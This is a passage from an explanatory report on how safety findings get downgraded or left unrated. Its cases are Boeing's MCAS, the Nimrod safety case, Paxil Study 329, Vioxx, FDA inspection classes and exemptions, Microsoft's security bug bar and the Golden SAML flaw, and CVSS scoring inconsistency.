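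A change of that size was a good reason to reopen the hazard rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard and safety assessments "were not consistently updated" as MCAS changed. The certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Nobody had identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload.

Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had informed the FAA many times of MCAS's wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work in flight tests. The committee accepted that some communications mentioned the change, but found that MCAS had never received much emphasis. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA also received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions remained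 in Boeing's internal documents.

Boeing made the function more powerful without changing its rating, whereas on the F-35, ratings were downgraded. A reviewer looking for lowered ratings would have found none.

Boeing's staff had a chance to look again that June, when a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. Trimming means setting the stabiliser so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. One engineer asked whether this was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague thought it was not a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft badly out of trim, as happened on both accident flights.

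At a meeting on 22 June 2016, the participants concluded that there was "no real requirement violation". They also discussed a false sensor reading, but decided that other systems would react to it and that MCAS would have a small effect in comparison. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single activation. The reasoning was in an email about the meeting, not in the formal certification records.

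After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators recreated the failure in a simulator. If the pilot did nothing to counter MCAS, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations. MCAS had activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

#### Calling MCAS part of an older system

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots moving between versions of an aircraft. Boeing's target was Level B training, which instructors can give through lectures or a computer course. In May 2013 the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, listed the risk of missing that target among the programme's open issues, and mentioned a change to the autopilot caused by MCAS.

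That same month, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call the function. According to an email summarising the discussion, presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. An entry in a company database listed the cost of changing manuals and training as one reason.

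Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that employees had repeatedly named the function to regulators and customers and described it as new. The committee agreed that MCAS was technically part of Speed Trim and that Boeing had sometimes called it new. It objected to Boeing's reason for describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim, which employees had put in writing. No comparable document shows anyone keeping the hazard rating at Hazardous to save money, so the evidence of motive is much stronger for the description than for the rating.

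The description probably affected how closely the FAA examined MCAS. During certification, FAA staff and Boeing settled difficult questions in documents called issue papers. They wrote 88 for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the function, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way rule-writers had not anticipated. It also thought writing the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

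Boeing's internal document had rated the failure Hazardous on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway stabiliser. About three hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew.

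Boeing thought pilots could manage without knowing about MCAS because they had all learned a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and it expected an MCAS failure to look like one. But a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also set off other cockpit warnings, including some about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these at once. It compared the two fatal flights with an earlier Lion Air flight that had the same fault and landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

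#### Who could have objected

The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to do certification work on its behalf. At least four of them prepared, reviewed, approved or received the documents that recorded the ten-second result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no indication that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. One representative had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another had approved the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.

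The FAA initially retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification. Boeing's management did not provide much of a check either. Teal, who approved the design of MCAS, told the committee's staff he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a slow pilot response could be catastrophic.

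An FAA office began reviewing the certification of MCAS in January 2019, between the two crashes. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), the office's draft report found that Boeing had complied with every requirement, but implied that Boeing and the FAA had made faulty assumptions about pilots' reactions. The second aircraft crashed while managers were still reviewing the draft, and the FAA never finished it.

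Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX. FAA (2021), a summary of the agency's review of the aircraft, lists the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing employees had asked about both by June 2016.

### Nimrod: a fire hazard with no classification

Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on the hot, exposed cross-feed pipe. He had led the independent review of the accident, which reported in 2009.

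The Nimrod had a safety case that should have dealt with this danger. BAE Systems drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ, another British defence company, was the independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the safety case at £400,000 and describes it as retrospective, since the aircraft was already in service. BAE Systems had to deliver the safety case itself, with no launch to delay.

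The company left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's criticisms as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At least one hazard was in both groups: H73, which covered the risk of a catastrophic fire around the cross-feed pipe and a connected duct. Because of this overlap, the two figures can't be added together, but the work on at least 40 per cent of the hazards was unfinished.

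H73 had no rating, so nobody had to argue that it was minor, and the ministry's team had nothing to dispute. If it had been rated low risk, somebody might have asked about the fuel and the hot pipe.

Anyone with the full list could have found the problem by counting the unfinished entries. But the review found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. QinetiQ's independence was of little use if it relied on the company's description of the safety case.

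A further warning came that November, when the duct named in H73 ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Aerossurance, the review found that this should have been a "wake up call". It also identified organisational causes, including that commercial pressure to save money conflicted with keeping the fleet flying safely, managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty, and technical skills had been lost.

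The review blamed the flaws in the safety case on "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", in an extract published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems replied in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). It acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly. This admission concerned process, but the review had also accused the company of misleading its customer.

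## How do serious findings lose their rating in drug trials and inspections?

BAE Systems listed the Nimrod aircraft's fire hazard without rating it. In drug trials and inspections, companies and regulators have instead given serious findings a milder name, a vaguer cause or a less severe rating. In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested an antidepressant on teenagers and recorded most of their suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Merck told regulators that the cause of a trial patient's death was unknown, although someone at the company had concluded that its painkiller was probably responsible. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reduced the severity of inspection results for more than 100 Indian drug plants between 2013 and 2018.

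A company that runs a trial usually hopes to sell the drug, so it has a reason to prefer the milder description of a safety finding. The FDA can also have a reason to prefer it, because patients suffer and Congress complains when hospitals run short of a medicine.

### How a patient's complaint becomes a number

Doctors in a trial record adverse events, meaning any unwanted change in a patient's health, whether or not the drug caused it. In SmithKline Beecham's Study 329, the doctor at each site asked patients an open question, such as whether they had felt different since the last visit, and wrote down what had happened. The doctor then rated the severity of each event as mild, moderate or severe. Separately, an event counted as serious if it put the patient in hospital, involved a suicidal gesture or seemed serious to the doctor, so a severe headache was not necessarily a serious event.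 The doctor also judged whether the drug had caused the event, choosing one of five answers from "unrelated" to "related".

Company staff then coded each description by replacing the doctor's words with a standard dictionary term, so that "threw up" and "vomited" would count as the same thing, and grouped the terms by body system. Comparing two groups of patients requires some coding, but the choice of term can put an event under a different body system. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a sore throat. In SmithKline Beecham's dictionary it became "pharyngitis", an inflammation, and so counted as a respiratory problem. In someone taking this type of antidepressant, a sore throat can also be a muscle reaction that starts in the nervous system.

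### Study 329: suicidal behaviour under another name

Study 329 compared paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, with an older drug called imipramine and with a placebo. It involved 275 patients aged 12 to 18 and lasted eight weeks, with a longer follow-on phase for those who responded. A 2001 article in a psychiatry journal, with Martin Keller as first author, concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for teenagers.

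Le Noury and colleagues went back to the company's records and found that neither drug did significantly better than the placebo on any outcome specified in the trial's protocol. They also recoded the adverse events using MedDRA, the dictionary that the FDA now uses, which has terms such as "suicidal ideation" and "self harm/attempted suicide". Their counts of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour were higher than the earlier ones.

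| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's trial report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The new dictionary accounts for only part of the rise from 5 to 11. The reanalysis also included events that happened while patients were coming off the drug, which the company seems to have assigned to the follow-on phase. Some adverse events were missing from the company's listings. The team found 159 events of all kinds in the forms of 31 paroxetine patients, where the company had listed 136.

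In both the article's count and the reanalysis, patients on paroxetine were about five times as likely as those on placebo to show suicidal behaviour. But the article's difference of 5 patients to 1 could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.21 for the article's figures and 0.02 for the reanalysis, and the conventional threshold for statistical significance is below 0.05. If the reanalysis had counted two fewer paroxetine patients, its p-value would be 0.06. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other coders might reach different totals, and name three cases in particular.

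They ran no significance tests on harms, because the protocol called for plain description. They objected that Keller's team, and later the company, had dismissed unfavourable harms data as not statistically significant. Under that rule, a coder's decision about a few patients can determine whether a harm counts in a trial this small.

The 2001 article also made the difference harder to see by grouping psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the figures are 61 and 15. The article left out any event that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients. It reported 265 adverse events of all kinds on paroxetine, against 338 in the company's report and 481 in the reanalysis.

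The doctors who saw the patients had rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, compared with 6 on placebo. Those ratings stayed in the company's appendices, but the headings the events were listed under changed.

There is less evidence about why this happened. SmithKline Beecham was using the same dictionary for its other work at the time, so probably nobody picked "emotional lability" to hide suicide attempts in this trial. *Duty to Warn*, a paper defending the FDA's suicide warning on antidepressants, describes how Sharma and colleagues reviewed trial reports on paroxetine and three other antidepressants and also found suicide attempts labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression". I think that makes a plot less likely, but it also means that summary tables could have misled doctors about several drugs.

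Most of the evidence of a commercial motive concerns how the company used the article. The firm, by then GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The charges included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it, and the allegations included helping to prepare and distribute a misleading article. GSK later told researchers that the article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading.

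Le Noury and colleagues, who did the reanalysis, disclosed that one of them had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in paroxetine cases and that a law firm had paid another for work on a class action over Study 329. The team coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, which should have limited any bias.

The journal did not attach an expression of concern to the article until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

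Better coding would not recover events that nobody recorded. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression*, a commentary on the trial evidence, notes that most trials relied on patients to mention suicidal events unprompted. One comparison found that this missed more than half of the events that systematic questioning picked up. Patients on the drug might also be more likely than those on placebo to mention such events, perhaps because of side effects, which would make the drug look worse than it is.

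### ADVANTAGE: a death of unknown cause

A 73-year-old woman died during ADVANTAGE, Merck's trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. A death could not be rated as mild, but the company still had to record its cause. People already worried that the drug might cause heart attacks, so a death from heart trouble would have counted against it in a way that an unexplained one would not.

California Healthline's *Merck Officials Reportedly Ignored Conclusion About Death in Vioxx Trial* summarises a New York Times report based on Merck's emails. According to that summary, a vice president for clinical research repeatedly asked a colleague to revise his position on a death in a Vioxx trial "so that we don't raise concerns". Merck gave the cause of death as "unknown" in later reports to the FDA and in a 2003 paper. It eventually took Vioxx off the market over safety concerns.

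"Unknown" can be an honest entry, because doctors often can't say for certain why an older patient died, especially without an autopsy. A company could reasonably decline to print one scientist's best guess as a fact. A few quoted emails may also leave out medical arguments made elsewhere. But the reason quoted here is about how others would react to the entry, not the patient's condition. If the company doubted the diagnosis, it could have recorded it as "probable" and explained why, or sent the case to outside doctors who did not know which drug she had taken.

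### Who decides what an FDA inspector found?

The FDA also inspects the factories that make medicines. Its investigators list objectionable conditions on Form 483 and propose one of three classes for the inspection. FDA (2024) defines the classes as follows.

| Class | What it means | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | The investigator found nothing objectionable | Nothing, though staff may raise points for discussion |
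| Voluntary action indicated | The investigator found objectionable conditions, but they do not warrant official action | Correct them voluntarily |
| Official action indicated | The firm is not in compliance | Take preventive or corrective action |

Someone other than the investigator usually sets an inspection's final class. Under FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report Conclusions and Decisions* (2022), a directive for field staff, a supervisor reviews the investigator's report. After a routine inspection, the supervisor can normally finalise a class of no action or voluntary action. Cases that may need official action go to compliance officers, and some then go to one of FDA's product centres, such as its drug centre. Several people can therefore soften a harsh proposal, but a lenient one may never reach anyone whose job is to question it.

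The directive also ties the class to what the agency does next. The final class must be official action if staff send a warning letter, and voluntary action if they send an untitled letter, a milder notice. So a plant may end up in the voluntary class because its violations were minor, or because the FDA decided for some other reason not to send a warning letter.

Official action can block a firm's new products. The FDA inspected Mylan's plant in Morgantown, West Virginia, in March and April 2018, and FDA's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2018), a warning letter dated that November, cited significant violations of manufacturing rules. The agency said it might withhold new approvals linked with the site, according to Citeline's *Mylan gets warning for Morgantown site*. The FDA can choose whether to withhold them, however, so this restriction is less strict than the FAA's ban on red-cell risks.

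#### How often do officials lower the class?

Drawing on agency records she had obtained, the journalist Katherine Eban reported in the New York Times' *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (2019) that FDA officials had downgraded more than 100 Indian plants from "official action" to "voluntary action" between 2013 and 2018. The change allowed drugs from those plants to keep reaching American patients.

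This count doesn't show how often officials overrule investigators, because Eban doesn't give the total number of plants that investigators had recommended for official action in those years. Some of the 100 may have made repairs before the final decision, and others may have had weak cases against them.

Eban's reporting gives reasons to doubt that investigators were simply too strict. Peter Baker, an FDA investigator, found fraudulent or deceptive data in 29 of the 38 Indian plants he inspected. At one, the sterility records were perfect, but most of the samples they described did not exist. During a trial of unannounced and short-notice visits that began around the start of 2014, the share of Indian inspections that ended in official action rose by almost 60 per cent, by Eban's analysis. Firms that know the inspection date can prepare for it, so they have less need to get findings downgraded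 later. The FDA ended the trial in July 2015 and did not explain why.

#### The case for letting the centre decide

*Who Decides if my FDA Inspection is Classified OAI?* (Chapman, 2022) describes how FDA officials defended the system at a 2022 conference. They said an investigator sees one plant for a short time, while reviewers also have the firm's reply, its record at that plant and others, and advice from specialists in chemistry or microbiology. Reviewers weigh the risk to patients, and because the agency is enforcing the law, its lawyers must be satisfied that the evidence would support a violation. GAO's findings give another reason to want experienced reviewers, since investigators have been leaving faster than the FDA could hire and many of those now doing inspections are relatively new.

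FDA's *Notification of Interested Parties When a Bioresearch Monitoring Inspection Is Classified* (2025), a procedure for inspections of animal-drug research, explains that the agency must prove objectionable conditions before it can put an inspection in the official-action class, the worst one. When a company applies for approval, however, the company must prove that its drug is safe and effective. FDA staff can therefore reject a study's data as unreliable without putting the inspection in the worst class. Under rules like these, a downgrade may mean only that the FDA could not prove its case, so it does not show that the site was fine.

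Reviewers also give firms credit for what they do after an inspection. If a firm has replaced a contaminated machine, the lower class reflects a lower residual risk, as it would if the aircraft company had rewritten its brake software. But the FDA also counts commitments to make corrections, which don't reduce the risk until the firm carries them out, and Baker's findings suggest that some of these firms' paperwork deserved little trust.

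If a penalty might leave patients without a medicine, reviewers also carry out a drug-shortage evaluation before the final decision. An investigator would not see the risk of a shortage on the factory floor and may well be the wrong person to judge it, but that risk does not affect whether the vials contain metal.

### When closing a factory would also hurt patients

The FDA had dealt with both unsafe drugs and drug shortages. In 2008 a contaminated blood thinner from China killed dozens of Americans, and the agency became stricter with foreign manufacturers. By 2010 hospitals were short of cancer drugs and of the medicines they keep on emergency carts. More than 200 critical drugs were scarce, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Low profits had driven many manufacturers out of the market, and FDA enforcement had worsened the shortages by temporarily shutting some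 production lines.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, responded by having its small drug-shortage team report directly to her deputy. Former officials told ProPublica that the team then began giving its views whenever compliance staff moved to penalise a manufacturer. Sometimes it looked for another supplier, and sometimes it recommended letting a banned factory keep sending particular drugs to the United States.

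ProPublica found in June 2025 that the FDA had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 factories since 2013. One of the factories was Sun Pharma's plant at Halol in western India, where inspectors in 2022 found what looked like metal shavings on equipment, and water leaking near areas where workers made sterile drugs. The FDA banned imports from the plant but exempted more than a dozen of its products. When it banned two factories run by another Indian company, Intas, in 2023, it granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time.

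The FDA exempted these drugs from the ban without downgrading its findings or saying that Halol had become clean. It kept the ban in force after inspectors found new failings in June 2025. It also removed some exemptions as supplies recovered, leaving five Halol drugs exempt by that month.

Woodcock called the exemptions a practical approach and said the agency believed the drugs were safe. She argued that without the exemptions, the FDA might have had to turn to a completely unknown manufacturer. The FDA required extra checks on exempted drugs before shipment, in some cases by an independent laboratory, and a former official said this made a bad drug very unlikely. Current and former inspectors replied that the checks relied on companies the FDA had banned partly for giving it unreliable test results.

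The FDA could have routinely tested the drugs itself but did not, though Woodcock acknowledged that regular testing would have increased its confidence. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from the Sun plant and the two Intas plants, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of them. Woodcock may have been right that a shortage would have done more harm, but the FDA collected too little evidence to check.

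Reporters could count the exemptions by comparing archived copies of the FDA's public list of banned factories, which named the exempted drugs. The agency said it had no complete list. Few people knew where to look. Congress had required yearly reports on how the FDA relaxed its rules to prevent shortages, but the agency did not mention these exemptions until 2024, in a footnote. By contrast, a plant that officials have moved to voluntary action looks like every other plant in that class, which is why Eban needed internal records.

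The criteria are also unclear to outsiders. Two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2025), asked the FDA how it defines a drug at risk of shortage when deciding on reclassifications, and what metrics it considers before issuing a downgrade or an exemption. A loose definition would let almost any popular generic count as at risk.

### Deadlines, sales and supply

Deadlines probably explain less here than they do in spaceflight. The main phase of Study 329 ended in May 1997 and the article came out four years later, so its authors had time to describe the suicidal behaviour clearly. The company had no approved use in teenagers to protect, but a favourable article could help it persuade doctors to prescribe the drug to them anyway. In the ADVANTAGE emails, the stated worry was raising concerns, which suggests the motive was sales or reputation rather than a deadline.

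An FDA compliance officer has 45 days from receiving a complete case to decide the final class, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. Official action needs more reviewers and more legal work, so an officer near the deadline might prefer the milder class. If that happened often, downgrades would cluster just before the deadline, a pattern that researchers have looked for in the FDA's drug approvals. Neither Eban nor ProPublica reports such a pattern for inspections, and the officials they describe were mostly worried about supply.

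The FDA also faced commercial pressure. Woodcock said the agency knew which factories performed badly but feared that companies would sue if it refused to approve new drugs because of past violations. The agency has granted Sun Pharma more than 250 generic approvals since the late 2000s, while its inspectors kept reporting problems. Those approvals made the company a larger supplier, which made its factories harder to close.

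Protecting a company's sales does not justify softening a factory's inspection rating or releasing a drug. Preventing a shortage can justify releasing a drug, because a patient who misses chemotherapy may die, but it does not justify softening the rating. The FDA kept these decisions separate at Halol, where it banned the factory's drugs but exempted certain named ones. When the FDA factors a possible shortage into the rating, a hospital choosing between suppliers sees "voluntary action" and cannot tell whether the plant was acceptable or its drugs were merely needed.

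## Who decides how serious a software flaw is before release?

When software teams rate the severity of a flaw, they consider how much work a repair would take and how soon the product is due, much as FDA reviewers may consider a drug shortage before they decide how badly a factory failed its inspection. Microsoft tried to prevent this for security flaws with a table that set their severity in advance. The company also spent years dismissing an engineer's warning about a flaw in its sign-on software, saying the flaw did not cross a "security boundary". Russian hackers later used that flaw against US government agencies.

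### From bug report to release blocker

Before a release, programmers, testers and managers triage the open bugs, deciding what to do about each one. They usually record a bug's severity separately from its priority, which is how soon somebody should fix it. For example, a misspelt company name on the opening screen is harmless but urgent, while a severe bug, such as a crash that destroys files, can probably wait if it happens only with a printer that hasn't been sold for ten years.

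A release blocker is a bug that the team must fix before shipping. The team can shorten its list of blockers by fixing a bug, lowering its severity, or keeping the severity the same but postponing the repair until the next version.

Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, writes that teams doing triage weigh how much code they would have to retest, how close the release is, how many users the change would affect, and whether the bug is holding up other work. Sullivan worked on Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, its rules for building secure software. He thought these considerations were fair for ordinary bugs but that none should count for security bugs. An attacker can exploit an unfixed hole just as easily whether the team found it a year or a week before its deadline.

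Microsoft had earlier asked staff to score each security bug from 1 to 10 on five questions, including how much damage it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, and then average the answers. Sullivan gives an invented example in which a developer and a tester score the same flaw in a web page. The developer thinks an attack would take an expert a long time, and his scores average 3.8. The tester knows that free tools can automate the attack, and her scores average 10. They describe the damage in identical words, but he rates it 5 and she rates it 10. The team would have fixed the bug before release if the tester had found it first, but might well have shipped it if the developer had.

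### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft's replacement was the bug bar, a table that classifies flaws by their effects. The person filing a bug picks one of six effects, such as information disclosure or denial of service. They then record whether the flaw is in a server or a user's computer, along with details such as whether the attacker needs an account, and the table gives the severity. These rows paraphrase the sample that Sullivan printed.

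| What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Run their own code on a server, from a distance and without logging in | Critical |
| Do the same after logging in | Important |
| Put a server permanently out of action after logging in | Moderate |
| Crash a program on one person's computer until they restart it | Low |

Microsoft required its internal teams to fix every security bug rated above Low before release. Sullivan, a Microsoft employee, wrote that the company never relaxed this policy, however close the release was, but he gave no figures on how often teams followed it.

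He also showed other companies how to build the bar into their bug-tracking software. In his design, the software sets the bug-bar severity from the bug's effect and details, and nobody can enter it by hand. A team may give the bug a higher general severity than the bar does, but not a lower one.

The person filing the bug still chooses its effect, and one option is "Not a Security Bug". In Sullivan's design this is the default, and the default details produce a rating of Low. A bug that nobody examined closely would therefore fall below the bar. A manager in a hurry could get the same result by refiling a security bug as an ordinary one, just as the imaginary aircraft company could have refiled its brake fault under maintenance.

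Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* explicitly allows some downgrades. A team can reduce certain server flaws from Critical to Important if the attack requires user action. A team following Sullivan's standard would gain little from this, because both levels block the release.

#### Exceptions to a bar that never moves

Teams could also ask for an exception. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a 2012 text on the last stage before release, describes a Final Security Review that should begin four to six weeks before the product ships. The security team re-examined every security issue that the product team had deferred or rejected, which directly checked earlier downgrades. No product was supposed to pass with a known vulnerability, even one rated Low, but a security advisor could pass it "with exceptions" if the overall risk seemed tolerable. If the advisor and the product team could not agree,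 the product team had to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives, usually with a business justification.

Microsoft's current guidance, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, tells organisations never to relax the bug bar, but also says that every organisation will eventually have to accept some security risks for business reasons. A team that wants an exception must give its reasons, a repair plan and an expiry date, and must apply again if the repair isn't done by then.

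These exceptions are waivers. As under the FAA's policy, the lower a flaw's rating, the less senior the manager who has to approve one.

Microsoft's bug bar for online services can't cover every flaw, and Microsoft reserves the right to classify the others at its own discretion.

### A flaw on the wrong side of the boundary

In 2016 Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who investigated break-ins at important customers, began studying Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a product that let employees log in once to use nearly every program they needed, on their employer's own servers and in the cloud. Harris found that an intruder who got into the AD FS server could copy a secret key and use it to forge login tokens. The intruder could then pose as any user in the cloud and leave almost no trace.

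ProPublica reported in 2024 that Harris took the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported vulnerabilities the company needs to address. Its staff declined to act. They argued that an attacker would first have to break into a server on the customer's premises, and that this break-in, not the later move to the cloud, crossed the security boundary.

This reasoning has some merit, since an attacker who already controls the server can do a great deal of harm regardless of other defenses. But Microsoft was telling customers that the cloud was the safest place for their data, when for anyone using AD FS it was only as safe as the server in their own office.

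The boundary ruling put the flaw outside the class of problems the staff fixed, so they did not have to argue, as they would for a low severity rating, that forged tokens would do little damage. Former employees told ProPublica that "security boundary" had no formal definition when Harris made his report. One of them, Nate Warfield, recalled that the company used the phrase whenever it did not want to fix something. Outside researchers printed T-shirts and stickers that read "______ is not a security boundary".

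Microsoft published its criteria in September 2018, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (2018). gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it determines the severity of security bugs* summarises them as two questions. Does the flaw violate the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and is it severe enough to meet the bar? The answer to the first question can be no even if the flaw could do a lot of damage.

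That year Harris learned that a forged token would also bypass multifactor authentication, the extra step of entering a code from a phone. He went back to the response centre, which by then had a written definition, and got the same answer.

#### Sales, not a launch date

Harris also asked the product's managers to warn customers and tell them to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a permanent fix. According to Harris, product manager Mark Morowczynski objected that a warning would tip off attackers. Morowczynski also said that turning the feature off would inconvenience the federal government while Microsoft was hoping to win a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud contract, and would weaken an advantage over its rival Okta. Harris recalled him calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

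Three colleagues confirmed that Harris complained about the refusal at the time, but the reasons given for it come from his memory. Morowczynski did not return ProPublica's calls. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft.

AD FS was already on the market, so nobody was protecting its launch, but former staff described other pressures. They said Microsoft promoted people for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs, and that the response centre had too few people to handle the hundreds or even thousands of reports it received each month. Dustin Childs, who had worked there, said this trained staff to look for ways to reach "won't fix". Staff often told researchers that the next version would deal with a problem, though it might be years away.

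Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that its assessment of the flaw "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". There is some support for this from the security firm CyberArk, which found the same weakness and published it in 2017 under the name Golden SAML. Before publishing, CyberArk described the idea to about ten researchers from various companies, and they were dismissive too.

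Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. Once inside their victims' networks, the hackers used Golden SAML, among other methods, to take data from the cloud. The victims included the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on in AD FS, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

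Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. That is consistent with the response centre's ruling that Golden SAML was not a vulnerability Microsoft needed to fix. Smith also said the attackers had used Golden SAML in only 15 per cent, or about nine, of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified, though he acknowledged that there were other victims. An earlier warning would not necessarily have protected those nine, because they might have kept the convenient feature on. However, the New York Police Department agreed to turn it off after Harris visited.

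### How much do ratings vary without any pressure?

The dispute over AD FS involved a large contract, but people also disagree about severity when they have nothing to gain. Much of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to do anything. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical.

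Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. In one, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Of the participants, 58 per cent said this attack requires the victim to do something, since the victim has to open the page, and the rest said it does not. The official guidance favours the majority's answer, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read the official documents.

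Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws again, and 68 per cent of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 67 were unchanged, 24 were lower and 27 were higher, so ratings fell about as often as they rose when no release was at stake. Ordinary inconsistency would therefore be a poor explanation if nearly all of a company's ratings fell in the month before a launch.

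Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked questions that experts argue about, and participants worked from short descriptions, so ratings in everyday work may be more consistent. One participant in the survey thought a weakness deserved a Low score and worked backwards to get it, arbitrarily stating that the attacker would need physical access to the device.

Organisations also disagree with each other. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has for decades been the standard public source of severity scores. More than 450 other bodies, including software vendors, research firms and open-source projects, can register and score flaws too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the two sets of scores for about 44,000 flaws and found that they differed in 61 per cent of cases.

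One of their examples is a 2019 flaw in runC, a program that runs software in sealed-off compartments called "containers". The flaw let an attacker break out of a container. For each source, the table shows two of the eight answers and the score that the CVSS formula calculates from all eight.

| Who rated it | How complex is the attack? | What privileges does it need? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
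| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Two analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical all distribute versions of the Linux operating system. None of the published ratings matches the one from the analysts, who found that they first needed full control inside the container. But every score is in the High band, so a company that decides by band would have treated the flaw the same way whichever source it used. The analysts worked on Canonical's version of Linux, which may be why they agreed with Canonical about complexity.

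In some disagreements over severity, both ratings are correct. For example, a security feature that one distributor turns on by default can make a flaw harder to exploit there than elsewhere. Other disagreements are harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws of the same type, in the same product, that Microsoft had described in identical words. Microsoft had rated the flaws differently in 75 of the 159 groups. Its descriptions often come from templates, so some of those flaws may have differed in ways the text did not mention.

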